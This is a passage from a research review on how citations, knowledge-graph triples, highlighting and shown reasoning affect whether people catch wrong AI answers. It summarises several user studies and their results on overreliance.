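When a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Relying on the sources was generally reasonable, which made it hard to reject the wrong answers they seemed to support. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources found at least one that supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the others.

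These results don't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supporting and non-supporting sources, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The bottom row of the table also covers only 48 decisions. Because everyone saw both the answer and its sources, the study can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the sources.

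Even so, a triple without its qualifier, like the one about the drug and relapse, is the kind of evidence that would cause this problem. Expertise may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians were working in their own field, and experienced LinkQ users also accepted wrong answers when the query looked right.

### Whether people open the evidence

A link from a triple to its source helps only if people follow it. In earlier studies of AI answers with links to web pages, people opened the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead put the evidence in the same window, where participants could open it with a click.

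In one study, 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the AI's certainty and two evidence documents they could open. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's certainty.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The explanations quoted or summarized the evidence, so some people probably felt they had already seen enough.

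Participants used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 32.1% with one kind of explanation, and 39.5% with the other. These differences were not significant. The CSIRO explanations made people miss many more errors, but participants there couldn't read the article. Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is beside them, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

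Warren and colleagues gave every participant access to the documents, so they couldn't measure how much the documents improved people's decisions. Opening a document doesn't mean reading it carefully, and participants who chose to do more research hadn't necessarily noticed that the verdict was wrong. Paid participants with only eight claims to review may also be more diligent than ordinary users.

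Ordinary users often have no source to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot and user messages from real conversations. Among the chatbot responses that qualified for the analysis, 31.9% attributed information to a source, but only 1.33% included a web address.

If triples affect people the way the written explanations did, showing them will make some users less likely to open the source. A safer design would show the source sentence with the triple, so that users don't have to decide to look for it.

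Warren and colleagues also hid the sources' names, and some participants treated numbers as a sign that the evidence was reliable. A triple such as (EBIT_margin, has_value, 3.4%) might look trustworthy for the same reason, even though it leaves out the company and the year.

### Linking an answer to individual facts

The closest test of explicit facts as a checking aid used data already in a table. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, in which a language model writes the name of a data field wherever the text needs a value, and software fills in the value. In a summary of a basketball game, for example, the model writes "visitor.city" and the reader sees "Portland". The reader can point at the word to see which field it came from. A field with its value is much like the triple (visiting team, city, Portland).

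The researchers asked 60 people to look for errors in four game summaries each, two with these links and two without. They created each error by replacing one field with another whose value was slightly different, so pointing at an incorrect number should have shown that it came from the wrong field.

People found errors equally often with and without the links. With the links, they took 20% less time, felt 5% more confident, and found the task 14% easier.

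Three of the researchers checked the links in 20 summaries and found that more than 99% pointed to the right field. When software instead searched the finished text for values from the table, only 35% to 46% of its links were right. The same number can appear in many places in a basketball table, so software that adds links afterwards can easily choose the wrong field.

SymGen starts from data that is assumed to be correct, so the experiment tested whether people can compare an answer with explicit facts. With extracted triples, people would also have to compare the facts with the source, and they might skip that step because comparing the answer with the facts had become faster.

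Highlighting had a more worrying effect. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them, which the interface showed in color. The researchers then asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw responses written in the same way but with the highlighting removed.

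| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made people faster and more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. At these rates, highlights would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers were right. If 90% were right, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without, but they would catch far fewer of the errors with highlights.

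Highlights may have done more harm than SymGen's links because the errors were of different kinds. In SymGen's test, the error was in a linked value, so checking the link could reveal it. A highlighted answer can repeat every fact in the question correctly and then make a mistake in the calculation. The colors show that the answer used the facts, which could make a reader less suspicious of the calculation. A chain of correct triples that doesn't justify the conclusion could have the same effect.

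Clearer presentation may not be enough to help people find errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The study found no sign that the reasoning helped, though with so few students, the difference could be due to chance.

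Zhu and colleagues then tested many more answers with language models as the judges. Rewriting the reasoning in another style or adding statements about the model's confidence didn't help the judges recognize errors. New information did help, whether it came from comparing a mathematics answer with other attempts at the same problem or from an outside fact-check of a factual answer.

Turning a passage into a triple adds no information and may remove some. But a graph can show a conflicting triple from another document, which might give the reader a new reason to doubt the answer. Even if format didn't matter to these judges, it can still matter to people, as it did for the word puzzles in the *Graphionale* experiment.
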